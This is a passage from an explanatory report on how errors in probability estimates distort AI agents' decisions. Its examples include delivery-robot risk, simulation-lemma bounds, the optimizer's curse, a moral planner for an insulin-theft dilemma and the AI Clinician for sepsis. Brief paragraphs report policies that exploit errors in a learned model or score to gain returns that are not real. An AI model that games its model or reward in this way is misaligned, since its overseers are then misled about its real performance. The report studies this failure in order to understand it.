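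The gap between the two probabilities is widest at about 92 trips and then shrinks, because both approach certainty. After 1,000 trips, the estimated probability is more than 99 percent, but the expected number of injuries is still wrong by a factor of four, at 5 instead of 20. In the long run, the error therefore stops affecting an evaluation based only on whether anyone will get hurt, but it still affects one based on the number of injuries.

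Intuitions conflict over whether the owner should judge each trip separately or the whole year at once, and Lazar explains why in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. Many people think that sparing enough others a headache can outweigh a sufficiently small risk of death to someone. If people make that choice often enough, somebody will surely die, yet continuing to make it still seems permissible. A robot's designers have to choose, because the software must apply its limit either to each trip or to the whole year.

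The assumption that trips are independent and equally risky also needs checking. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same assumption to explain why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. If every step has the same chance of ending the attempt, the success rate declines exponentially with task length, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. He has since concluded that the chance of failure per step probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) replies that a mixture of tasks can produce this apparent fall even if the chance of failure is constant within each task.

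Suppose half the delivery robots in a fleet have worn brakes and a 0.04 risk of injuring someone on each trip, while the other half have no risk. The average risk is still 0.02, but a robot picked at random now has a 49 percent chance of injuring someone in 100 trips, compared with 87 percent if every robot had the average risk. The chance is lower because the injuries are concentrated in half the fleet. Among robots that have completed 50 trips without injuring anyone, the average risk per trip drops to about 0.005. This is because most of the robots with worn brakes have already injured someone and are no longer in the group, not because any robot has become safer.

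Language-model agents sometimes do worse than the formula predicts and sometimes better. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models over 23,392 task attempts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of 33 percent on tasks about four times as long. Its actual rate was 22.2 percent, a shortfall the paper attributes to errors that make later errors more likely. But the ten models together averaged 76.3 percent on short tasks and 50.5 percent on long ones, where the formula predicts about 34 percent.

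### The simulation lemma

In a longer job, an injury also affects what can happen afterwards. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, covers this more general case by bounding the difference between a policy's value in the agent's model and its value in the world.

The L1 distance measures the error in the transition estimates used in the lemma. For a given state and action, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of each next state. For the corridor it is |0.02 − 0.005| + |0.98 − 0.995| = 0.03. Half of this, 0.015, is the amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong outcome.

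Let ε be the largest L1 distance for any state and action. In the version given by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent knows the rewards exactly, then for every policy and every state s,

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

where V is the true value, V̂ is the value computed from the estimates, and γ is the discount factor, here less than 1.

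To prove the lemma, let E be the largest gap between V and V̂ over all states. Part of this gap arises in the next transition, where the model misplaces at most ε/2 of the probability. The values of two states can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), the value of earning the full reward forever, so after discounting, this part is at most γε / (2(1 − γ)). The rest of the gap arises later and is at most γE. So E ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)) + γE, and solving for E gives the lemma.

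With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100 and the lemma's bound is 4,950 times ε. An ε of 0.002 gives a bound of 9.9. The robot's ε of 0.03 gives a bound of 148.5, which is useless because two values between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100.

Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the recursion. It lets the model misplace a fresh ε/2 of the probability at each step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They instead track the probability on which model and world still agree, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. With exact rewards, this gives

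|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For ε = 0.002 the new bound is 9.0, hardly better than the old one. For ε = 0.03 it is 59.8. An example proves that no smaller bound can hold in general. In it, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but its model includes a probability of ε/2 per step of entering a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The original lemma is the best straight-line approximation to the new bound when errors are tiny.

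The delivery robot comes close to this worst case if its owner withdraws it permanently after the first injury. If the robot earns 1 for every trip it starts, its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or 33.6, but its model gives 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or 66.9.

| | Difference in value, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Actual difference for the robot | 33.3 |
| Lobel and Parr's bound | 59.8 |
| Original simulation lemma | 148.5 |

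The actual difference is smaller than the tight bound because the same error of 0.015 has the largest effect when one of the two risks is zero. A small risk takes away more expected work from a robot that would otherwise work forever than from one that will probably be out of service within a year anyway.

Most errors have a smaller effect than the one in the withdrawal example, where the model errs in the same direction on every trip and each injury makes the robot lose all future value. In a typical problem, some errors raise the estimated value and others lower it, and many concern states that the policy seldom reaches. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) accounts for these seldom-reached states by averaging the error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the model, instead of using the largest error anywhere.

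An example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), about deciding when to replace an engine, shows how far the bound can exceed the actual error. With 25 observations of each action in each state, the estimated values were off by 0.50 on average, while the bound averaged 14.0. (The survey uses a looser form of the lemma; the one above would give about 7.) Even so, all 1,600 models fitted in the experiment, with various amounts of data, led to the correct replacement policy. This is an easy case, with two states and only one transition that involves chance, but it shows that errors in the estimated values need not change the decision.

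A similar lemma in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)* (2021) bounds the error in a policy's expected costs for an agent under a risk limit. The designers could count injuries as costs and have the agent stay below the limit by the amount of the bound. But they would need to know how wrong the transition estimates might be, and the lemma assumes that the model already contains every state, including those with blocked fire exits.

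### Choosing the action that looks safest

So far the error has been the same whatever the robot chose. But an agent that compares many estimates tends to choose an option whose estimate is too favourable. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if every estimate is right on average.

Suppose the robot has ten corridors to choose from, each with a true risk of 0.02. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. Any one corridor, picked in advance, has an expected estimate of 0.02. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true figure, at about 0.005. This happens to be the figure the robot has had all along, so its mistake needs no explanation beyond having picked the best-looking of several corridors. (A normal distribution allows negative risks. Replacing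 them with zero raises the average only from 0.0046 to 0.0054.)

The corridors are equally dangerous, so the choice among them does no harm here. The harm comes when the robot compares the chosen corridor's estimate with a limit or with the slow route. With a limit of 0.01, a single corridor has a 16 percent chance of wrongly passing, and the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 82 percent. Giving a robot more options can therefore weaken a safety check, even when the check and the quality of the estimates stay the same.

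The effect fades when one option is much better than the others. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options and measured the expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimated value exceeds its true value. It is 0.85 standard deviations when the three options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three standard deviations apart. The original paper gave the middle figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

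Their remedy is to adjust each estimate toward what the agent had reason to expect beforehand. If experience suggests that corridor risks average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the estimates have an error of 0.01, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate a weight of one fifth. An estimate of 0.0046 then becomes about 0.017, which is over the limit. The reliability of this adjustment depends on the quality of the experience behind it.

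It also treats the errors as random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that systematic errors have the same effect and are harder to remove. In one of its examples, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with intensity until just below the maximum, then drops to zero. A straight line fits the data very well except at the far end, and an optimizer that uses the line chooses the far end. If the drop begins at 99 percent of full intensity, the line predicts 99.5 percent of the best possible benefit at full intensity, where the true benefit is zero. Training a second model on separate data to check the choice doesn't help, because that model is wrong in the same place.

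Bastani and colleagues then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using data arranged so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method, which evaluates an assignment by a model's predictions, still showed employment gains of around 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent reported in published studies of real refugees. The published gains may still be real, and one of the teams has since estimated its gains by a method that doesn't depend on such predictions. But the usual method would have shown large gains even if there were none. Of 55 recent papers in *Management Science* that optimized decisions from data, 53 evaluated the result by a model's predictions.

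*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation, in which a policy trained inside a learned transition model discovers transitions that the model misestimates and uses them to earn returns that don't exist in the real environment. This is a reason for caution about the reassuring engine example, because although errors scattered at random may well cancel, an agent that searches hard enough will find the ones that don't.

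Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect of searching harder. Their simulated robot arm compared 256 candidate plans at each step, using a scoring model trained on human judgements of which of two clips was better. The arm planned with the true physics, so the errors were in the score, not the transitions. In one test, 300 labels from one of the researchers agreed with the true ranking 97.6 percent of the time, excluding pairs too close to call. The arm opened a drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but never with harder search, which put more weight on the highest-scoring plans. Bakshi and Bose also note that an error shared by all the plans changes nothing, so the score's average accuracy matters less than how its errors vary among the plans being compared.

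An agent can reduce this risk by searching less hard, or by planning against a set of possible models instead of a single one.

### Estimates close to zero

For very small probabilities, the largest source of error is often the possibility that the whole analysis is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then

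P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of the catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument alone then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose the delivery robot's manufacturer redesigns it, and a safety analysis puts the new risk at one in a billion per trip. If the analysis has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is still 0.02, the overall risk is about 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000. That is 20,000 times the official figure, but the verdict on the corridor doesn't change, because the expected loss from an injury is only 0.02 points against a gain of 10. The corrected risk would reverse the verdict only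 if the accident meant a loss of more than 500,000 points. With the official figure, the loss would have to exceed 10 billion. The same doubt would raise the old estimate of 0.005 only to 0.005015. Accounting separately for the chance of a flawed analysis matters when the calculated risk is tiny and the stakes are enormous, which is the kind of case Ord and colleagues had in mind.

The risks of repeated trips aren't independent, because a flaw in the analysis would affect every trip. Over 100 trips, the chance of an injury is about 0.001 × 0.87, or 0.0009. Treating the trips as independent would give 0.002.

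When a calculated risk is close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it tends to raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, doubt could just as easily lower it. It is harder to find the other two numbers, the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is. For the first, they offer rough evidence. One study, correcting for uneven scrutiny, estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would merit retraction, and hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. The second is closer to a guess, and the total risk depends heavily on it. If the reader in their example had put it at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would have been only about twice the report's figure.

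Making the calculated probability even smaller doesn't help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the safety of particle experiments. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the difference between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁰ is negligible. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion does help, because two arguments that each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed will both be flawed only once in a million times. But if the manufacturer's second analysis relies on the same accident records as the first, errors in those records can invalidate both.

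## A robot deciding whether to steal insulin: one set of probabilities under several moral theories

Hal is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own, and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla, also diabetic, has some at home, but Hal has no permission to enter her house. Atkinson and Bench-Capon took this case from an older debate in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*. Coleman had argued that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla. Christie replied that necessity justifies taking it even if Hal cannot pay, since nobody should die because they are poor.

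*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) models the case as a planning problem. The program plans for Hal himself, but a care robot acting on his behalf would need the same plan. Unlike the merging car, which followed one moral principle at a time, this program can apply several theories at once, all to the same transition probabilities.

### The model

In the small version of the problem, each step lasts an hour, and the dilemma ends after two hours, when Hal's regular delivery arrives.

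| Action | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.6 |
| Wait | Hal lives and faces the choice again | 0.4 |
| Steal | Both live | 0.6 |
| Steal | Only Hal dies, because the insulin is not enough | 0.15 |
| Steal | Only Carla dies | 0.15 |
| Steal | Both die | 0.1 |

If Hal waits for both hours, he survives with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so he dies with probability 0.84. If he steals the insulin, he and Carla each die with probability 0.25.

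Kolker and colleagues call their model a multi-moral Markov decision process. It replaces the single reward function with several "moral considerations", each of which specifies what is morally relevant in a transition and how to combine that information with the probabilities. For act utilitarianism, a death counts as −10 and the program takes the expected value, which is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. For an absolute ban on stealing, the information is either true or false, and an action breaks the ban if any outcome with a probability above zero involves a theft. The ban therefore uses only whether each probability in the transition function is zero.

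The designers also rank the theories, and a higher-ranked theory takes priority. They give two theories equal rank when they are indifferent between them or unsure which should take priority. When equally ranked theories disagree, as these two do, the program needs another way to decide.

### Hypothetical retrospection

The method comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who observes in *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) that after a serious accident, companies seldom defend it as an expected consequence of a policy that was beneficial overall. They admit they should have done more, or they blame someone else. Hansson wanted a way of deciding that would still seem right after the accident. Before choosing, the decision maker imagines each major outcome and asks, from that point, whether the choice was acceptable given what was known when it was made. The decision maker then takes an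 option that is acceptable from every such viewpoint.

This is different from avoiding regret. Suppose a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building and no fire ever breaks out. The alarm was never needed, but the decision to install it was right because a fire was possible. If there is a fire, the owner may wish he had bought a much more expensive sprinkler system but still defend his decision, because a fire was improbable and the sprinklers would have made other investments impossible. Probabilities serve here as reasons in an argument, and Hansson does not require them to be used as weights.

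Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, made the procedure into something a program can run. For every possible outcome of every action, the program generates an argument that the action was acceptable, even though it led to that outcome. An argument for action A then "attacks" an argument for action B if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

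1. Did B's outcome violate a moral principle that A's outcome did not?
2. Was B more likely than A to violate that principle?

The second question allows for a reasonable gamble that went badly. In an example from Hansson, someone can either have an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. A person who loses the toss is worse off than if they had taken the apple, but can defend the choice by pointing out that the toss offered far better prospects, a defence that someone who took the apple doesn't have.

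When every action has outcomes under attack, the program adds up the probabilities of those outcomes for each action and picks the action with the lowest total. The 2025 paper calls this total the action's non-acceptability. The program therefore always returns a policy, unlike the merging car's program. Hansson's own fallback is to compare the least defensible outcome of each option and choose the option for which that outcome is least unacceptable, without adding up probabilities. The two rules can lead to different choices when an action is nearly always harmless but occasionally indefensible.

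The 2023 version also accepts probabilities in words. It uses a table by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent, in which "probable" means 75 percent, give or take 12, and "almost certainly not" means 7 percent, give or take 5. This helps when nobody has an exact figure, but some verdicts depend on differences much smaller than those ranges.

The paper's own test case includes a close decision. A library system must decide whether to recommend a book to a student the night before a test, using other students' borrowing records. Recommending it raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, with a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. If a pass is worth 1 and discovery is worth −5, recommending the book has an expected value of 0.29 and ignoring it has 0.30. The program ignores the book and rates that choice fully acceptable, with no outcome under attack. Had the chance of discovery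 been 0.047, recommending would have had the higher value and received that rating instead. The phrase "almost certainly not" covers both probabilities of discovery, and a rating of full acceptability doesn't show how close the decision was.

### How the program finds a policy

A plan can have many steps, so the program first has to narrow down the possible policies:

1. It starts from the initial state, with a rough estimate of the best result available under each theory.
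2. It adds the states that can come next, then works backwards from the latest ones, computing an expected result under each theory for every action.
3. It discards a result if another is at least as good under every theory and better under one.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has explored every state that a remaining policy could reach and the figures have settled.
5. For each remaining policy, it lists the possible histories and their probabilities.
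6. It compares those histories using the two questions, and selects the policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

Take the small version with utilitarianism and the ban on stealing at equal rank. Stealing has the higher expected utility, so the utilitarian questions put waiting under attack in every outcome where Hal dies, a total of 0.84. The ban puts stealing under attack in every outcome, a total of 1.0. The program tells Hal to wait. (These figures count each theory once per outcome, as the paper's worked example does. Its written formula counts every attack separately and would give 3.0 for stealing. The verdict is the same.)

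In the main experiment, each step lasts 10 minutes and the delivery is 200 minutes away. Without insulin, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step, and Carla has a 0.1 chance. Hal has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on his way to her house. He can also leave money. A large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin, and a small sum has a 0.1 chance. These runs treat Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare as two theories instead of combining them into one utilitarian total.

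| Theories | Verdict | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | Steal | 0 |
| Both at equal rank, plus a ban on stealing | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, plus a ban on stealing without compensation | Steal and leave the large sum | 0.147 |

Each run took about 45 to 60 milliseconds on a laptop, and the program explored 243 of the 286 combinations of state and time. These figures are weak evidence about larger problems, because this problem left eight policies to compare and a realistic one could leave very many.

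Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 arises because Hal may steal the insulin and die anyway. Their second question seems to rule that out, since stealing gave Hal the better chance of living. The figure fits Carla's risk instead. If Hal has to live through two steps and avoid arrest before he has the insulin, he gets it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128. Carla then has 18 steps without any, and dies with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 0.85. Multiplying the two gives 0.109. The ban adds the 0.128 chance that a theft takes place, which makes 0.237. Under the compensation rule, the addition is the chance of a theft that the money doesn't cover, 0.3 × 0.128, or 0.038, which makes 0.147. (The paper's table lists Carla's theory below Hal's in that last run, but the number is the one that equal ranks would produce.)

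This reconstruction also explains why the ban prevails in the small version but not in the large one. In the small version, Hal is certain to get the insulin once he decides to steal it, so the ban contributes 1.0. In the large version, he usually dies or is arrested first, so the ban contributes only 0.128. Under this calculation, the plan to steal is more acceptable because it will probably fail. People who believe in an absolute ban would probably not accept that, since they object to the attempt.

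Two further runs gave Hal the goal of having insulin, with a cost of 1 per step and a budget of 18.5. In the model, any policy with no chance of reaching the goal is assumed to exceed the budget, so the program discards waiting before it compares policies morally. In one of these runs, the only theories were Carla's welfare and the ban on stealing, yet the program still chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0. A score of 0 means that no remaining policy is better, and the budget had already removed waiting, which both theories would have preferred.

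### Raising the risk to Carla

The following calculation, which was done for this report and is not in the paper, shows how much the verdict depends on the estimate of Carla's risk. It uses the small version, keeps Hal's chance of dying after a theft at 0.25, and varies c, Carla's chance of dying after a theft, which the paper sets at 0.25.

| Theory | c = 0 | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
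|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Steal | Steal | Steal | Wait | Wait |
| Retrospection, Hal's and Carla's welfare at equal rank | Steal | Steal | Steal | Steal | Wait |
| Carla's welfare only | Either | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Hal's welfare only | Steal | Steal | Steal | Steal | Steal |
| Ban on stealing | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |

For a utilitarian, stealing leads to 0.25 + c expected deaths and waiting to 0.84, so the verdict changes from stealing to waiting as c rises past 0.59. Each percentage-point rise in c lowers the value of stealing by 0.1, but the verdict changes only once. This pattern fits a general distinction that Knoks and Slavkovik draw on in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, that good and bad come in degrees while right and wrong do not. Under any theory that has to choose between stealing and waiting, a gradual change in the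 estimate can change the scores gradually, but the verdict can only switch from one option to the other.

Retrospection's verdict changes at a higher value, c = 0.84. Waiting is under attack whenever Hal dies, which has probability 0.84, and stealing is under attack whenever Carla dies, which has probability c. Hal's 0.25 chance of dying after the theft counts against neither action, because stealing was still his better chance. When c is between 0.59 and 0.84, the procedure therefore recommends a theft that raises the expected number of deaths. At c = 0.8, for instance, stealing leads to 1.05 expected deaths and waiting to 0.84. The procedure isn't meant to minimise deaths, but it is hard to see why it should ignore Hal's death after a theft.

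If only Carla's welfare matters, any risk of her death above zero forbids the theft, however small. The verdict therefore depends on whether the model includes her death as a possible outcome. If an engineer left it out, the theory would give the robot no reason not to rob her, even though it counts only her welfare. Strict rankings are also sensitive to whether the risk is exactly zero. If Carla's welfare ranks above Hal's, a one-in-a-million risk to her outweighs his 0.84 chance of dying.

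The verdicts of the remaining two theories do not depend on c, so an agent that follows either one will make the same decision whether its estimate of Carla's risk is right or wrong.

Doubling the paper's estimate from 0.25 to 0.5 changes no verdict in the table. Verbal estimates are riskier, because Kent's "chances about even" (40 to 60 percent) just includes the utilitarian threshold and "probable" (63 to 87 percent) includes the threshold for retrospection. Adding a third policy, in which Hal waits an hour and steals if he is still alive, does not change the table. A shorter planning horizon matters more, because a utilitarian program that looked only one hour ahead would put Hal's risk from waiting at 0.6 and stop recommending theft at c = 0.35.

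### Moral values attached to transitions

*Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach to the same kind of problem. The designer lists moral values, such as prudence or greed, and marks each as positive, negative or neutral. Each transition promotes, demotes or does not affect each value. Promoting a positive value counts as causing good, and promoting a negative one counts as causing harm. Demoting a negative value counts as repairing harm if the agent caused that harm earlier.

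An agent with this model first looks for the policies with the lowest

harm caused − harm repaired + ε × harm repaired

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Among those policies, it chooses the one that does the most good by a matching formula. The last term ensures that causing harm and then repairing it is always worse than causing none. In the paper's example, the best of three routes causes one harm. The second causes two and repairs one, for a score of 1 + ε, and the third causes two and repairs none, although it does the most good.

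That example involves no chance, but the model has a transition function, and the agent averages its counts over the possible next states. In Hal's small problem, with each person's death as a separate negative value, stealing has an expected harm of 0.5 and waiting has 0.84 (again the author's own calculation). Like the utilitarian, the agent steals and would stop stealing at c = 0.59.

If theft is added to the list of negative values, it counts as much as a death, because Stojanovski and colleagues leave differences in importance between values to later work. Stealing then scores 1.5, and the agent waits whatever the risk to Carla, just as it would under an absolute ban on theft. If Hal then pays Carla in full, and the designer counts this as repairing the theft, the score falls to 0.5 + ε, and the agent steals as long as ε is below 0.34. Coleman and Christie's disagreement over compensation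 would then depend partly on the value of ε, a constant meant to discourage harm followed by repair.

### The modeller's judgement in the numbers

Someone who sets all these probabilities by hand can decide the moral question while appearing only to describe the facts. The insulin models give this objection some support. Hal's 0.6 chance of dying applies to each hour in the small version but to every ten minutes in the large one. The story is the same, yet his chance of surviving an hour without insulin falls from 40 percent to 0.4 percent, and Carla's chance of dying after a successful theft rises from 25 to 85 percent. Kolker and colleagues say that the verdict to steal matches intuition, since Hal's life is at greater risk, but readers might feel less sure of that intuition if they knew how likely a successful theft was to kill Carla.

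A model's structure can also contain a moral judgement. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's version of the case, compensation matters partly because Carla can use the money to replace her insulin before she needs it. In the large model, leaving more money seems to do nothing for her survival, since the two sums rank equally under the theories about welfare. That choice is harder to notice than a number because it isn't written anywhere in the model.

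The reply is that people make such assumptions anyway, and writing them down lets others challenge them. This is fair, and the project's published code makes such challenges easy. *The Machine Ethics Hypothetical Retrospection (MEHR) Planner*, published under the account name sameysimon, documents a file format that lists each transition's probability, next state and moral judgements. A critic can change a probability and run the program again. The discrepancies between the two insulin models could be found only because both sets of numbers were published.

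However, nobody can challenge a probability within the procedure. In 2023, Kolker and colleagues chose to generate all arguments from one shared set of information, so that the arguments could conflict only about morals. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's earlier scheme includes questions for disputing the facts, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action has the stated consequences. A program that used those questions could let Carla's doctor dispute the probability of 0.25.

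The retrospection program also treats a guess and a well-supported estimate alike. Hansson thinks they should have different moral force. If a physician has good evidence that one drug cures 80 percent of patients like hers and another cures 70 percent, she is probably obliged to prescribe the first. If the evidence for those figures is weak, she has more freedom to choose either. A modeller could represent that difference by giving Carla's risk as a range. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 would not change the utilitarian verdict, but a range of 0.1 to 0.7 would not settle it.

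## A sepsis treatment policy learned from hospital records

People wrote the probabilities for the merging car and for Hal and Carla by hand. If there are enough records, a program can instead estimate them by counting how often each outcome occurred.

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can progress to septic shock, in which intravenous fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure and the patient needs vasopressors, drugs that constrict blood vessels. More than 40 percent of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors have traditionally given fluids until the fluids stop helping and then added vasopressors, but the right balance between the two is still in dispute, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

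*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018) describes the AI Clinician, a program that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors.

### From patient records to transition counts

The training data came from 13,666 admissions to intensive care at a Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues turned them into a Markov decision process in four steps:

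1. They cut each record, which covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps. They summarised each step by 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results.
2. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups with similar measurements. Each group became a state, and death and discharge became two final states.
3. They divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, starting from none, which gave 25 possible treatments.
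4. They counted how often patients in each state who received each treatment moved to each next state.

The transition estimate is then a simple fraction:

T̂(s, a, s′) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the number of times doctors gave treatment a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that the patient was in state s′ four hours later. If doctors gave a treatment 200 times in some state and the patient moved to a particular worse state 30 of those times, the estimate for that transition is 30/200, or 0.15.

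The reward was 100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died, with a discount factor of 0.99. The program started with random treatments and computed the value of every state under them. It then switched each state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeated these two steps until no treatment changed. This method, called policy iteration, finds the best policy under the counted probabilities.

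With 750 states, 25 treatments and 752 possible next states, the table of transition probabilities has about 14 million entries. The records averaged about 14 steps, so the training data contain only about 200,000 transitions. That is an average of about 11 for each pair of state and treatment, and most transitions involve common treatments.

Komorowski and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the program to treatments that doctors gave fairly often and by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times. The first rule is a sensible precaution. The second could produce a wrong estimate if it deletes a rare outcome but keeps the treatment. A treatment given to 100 patients, four of whom then died, would have an estimated death rate of zero. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) later wrote, in a reply to critics titled *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and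 optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that actions associated with rare transitions are unavailable to the program, which would avoid that mistake.

### No deaths in 20 cases

Suppose doctors gave an unusual dose to 20 patients in the same clinical state, and none of them died. Counting deaths gives an estimated death rate of zero. But if the true rate were 10 percent, all 20 would still survive with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

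One remedy is a prior, an estimate that the agent has before it sees the data. The uniform prior treats every death rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, it has the same effect as adding one imaginary death and one imaginary survivor to the records:

(deaths + 1) / (cases + 2) = 1/22 ≈ 0.045

Another remedy is to calculate an upper limit on the death rate. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate p at which 20 survivals in a row would have a probability of 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives a p of about 0.14.

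Now suppose that the hospital forbids any treatment whose risk of death exceeds a set limit:

| Hospital's limit | Raw estimate, 0 | Uniform prior, 0.045 | Upper limit, 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 0.10 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 0.20 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Using the raw estimate, the hospital could give the dose even under a rule that forbids any chance of death. To bring the upper limit down to 0.01, it would need 299 patients in a row without a death. But if extensive records show that 12 percent of these patients die on the usual dose, a hospital that relies on the upper limit will keep the usual dose, although the new one is probably better.

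A planner that uses raw estimates will tend to choose treatments with little data. Suppose ten rarely used doses each have 20 recorded cases and a true death rate of 10 percent. There is a 73 percent chance that at least one of them shows no deaths, and the planner will choose that dose. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it is worst for the treatments with the fewest cases.

A different weakness of the uniform prior is that its estimate depends on how finely the designers divide the outcomes. With two outcomes, it adds two imaginary cases. With the AI Clinician's 752 next states, it would add 752 imaginary cases to the 20 real ones and put the chance of death at 1/772, or 0.0013. A better prior draws on similar patients. If 10 percent of patients in this state die on other doses, and an engineer counts that experience as ten cases, the estimate is 1/30, or 0.033. The engineer still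 has to decide how similar those patients are and how much weight to give them.

### Stronger treatment for sicker patients

All of these corrections deal with chance, and more data would eventually make them unnecessary. Confounding remains however many records there are. Doctors give stronger treatment to sicker patients, so the death rate recorded after a treatment is not the rate that the treatment causes. Severity is the confounder here, because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. With invented numbers for 2,000 patients:

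| Patients | Standard treatment | Strong treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 54 of 900 died (6%) | 4 of 100 died (4%) |
| Severely ill | 40 of 100 died (40%) | 270 of 900 died (30%) |
| Recorded total | 94 of 1,000 died (9.4%) | 274 of 1,000 died (27.4%) |
| Death rate if all 2,000 received it | 23% | 17% |

If severity is the only confounder, the strong treatment lowers the risk of death in both groups. But its recorded death rate is almost three times that of the standard treatment, because 90 percent of the patients who received it were severely ill. A planner that pooled the patients would choose the standard treatment for everyone, and 23 percent of them would die instead of 17 percent.

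The AI Clinician's states reduce this problem, because the 48 variables include many signs of severity and the program compares treatments only within a state. But this can correct only for what the database contains, and only as finely as 750 groups allow. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient looks sicker than his measurements indicate and raises the dose, but the patient dies. The record then shows a high dose followed by death in a seemingly average case. Methods of this kind assume that no such unrecorded factor exists, which is rarely true according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*.

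Some recorded decisions don't aim at survival. When further treatment seems futile, doctors may stop the vasopressors and let the patient die. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes agents that still copy the pattern of treatment withdrawal in the records. As an example, it presents a learned policy that lowers the vasopressor dose as blood lactate rises, although rising lactate is a sign that the patient is getting worse.

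### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Testing an unproven policy on patients would be dangerous, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value from the records of patients whom doctors had treated without it. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient a weight. At every step, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios.

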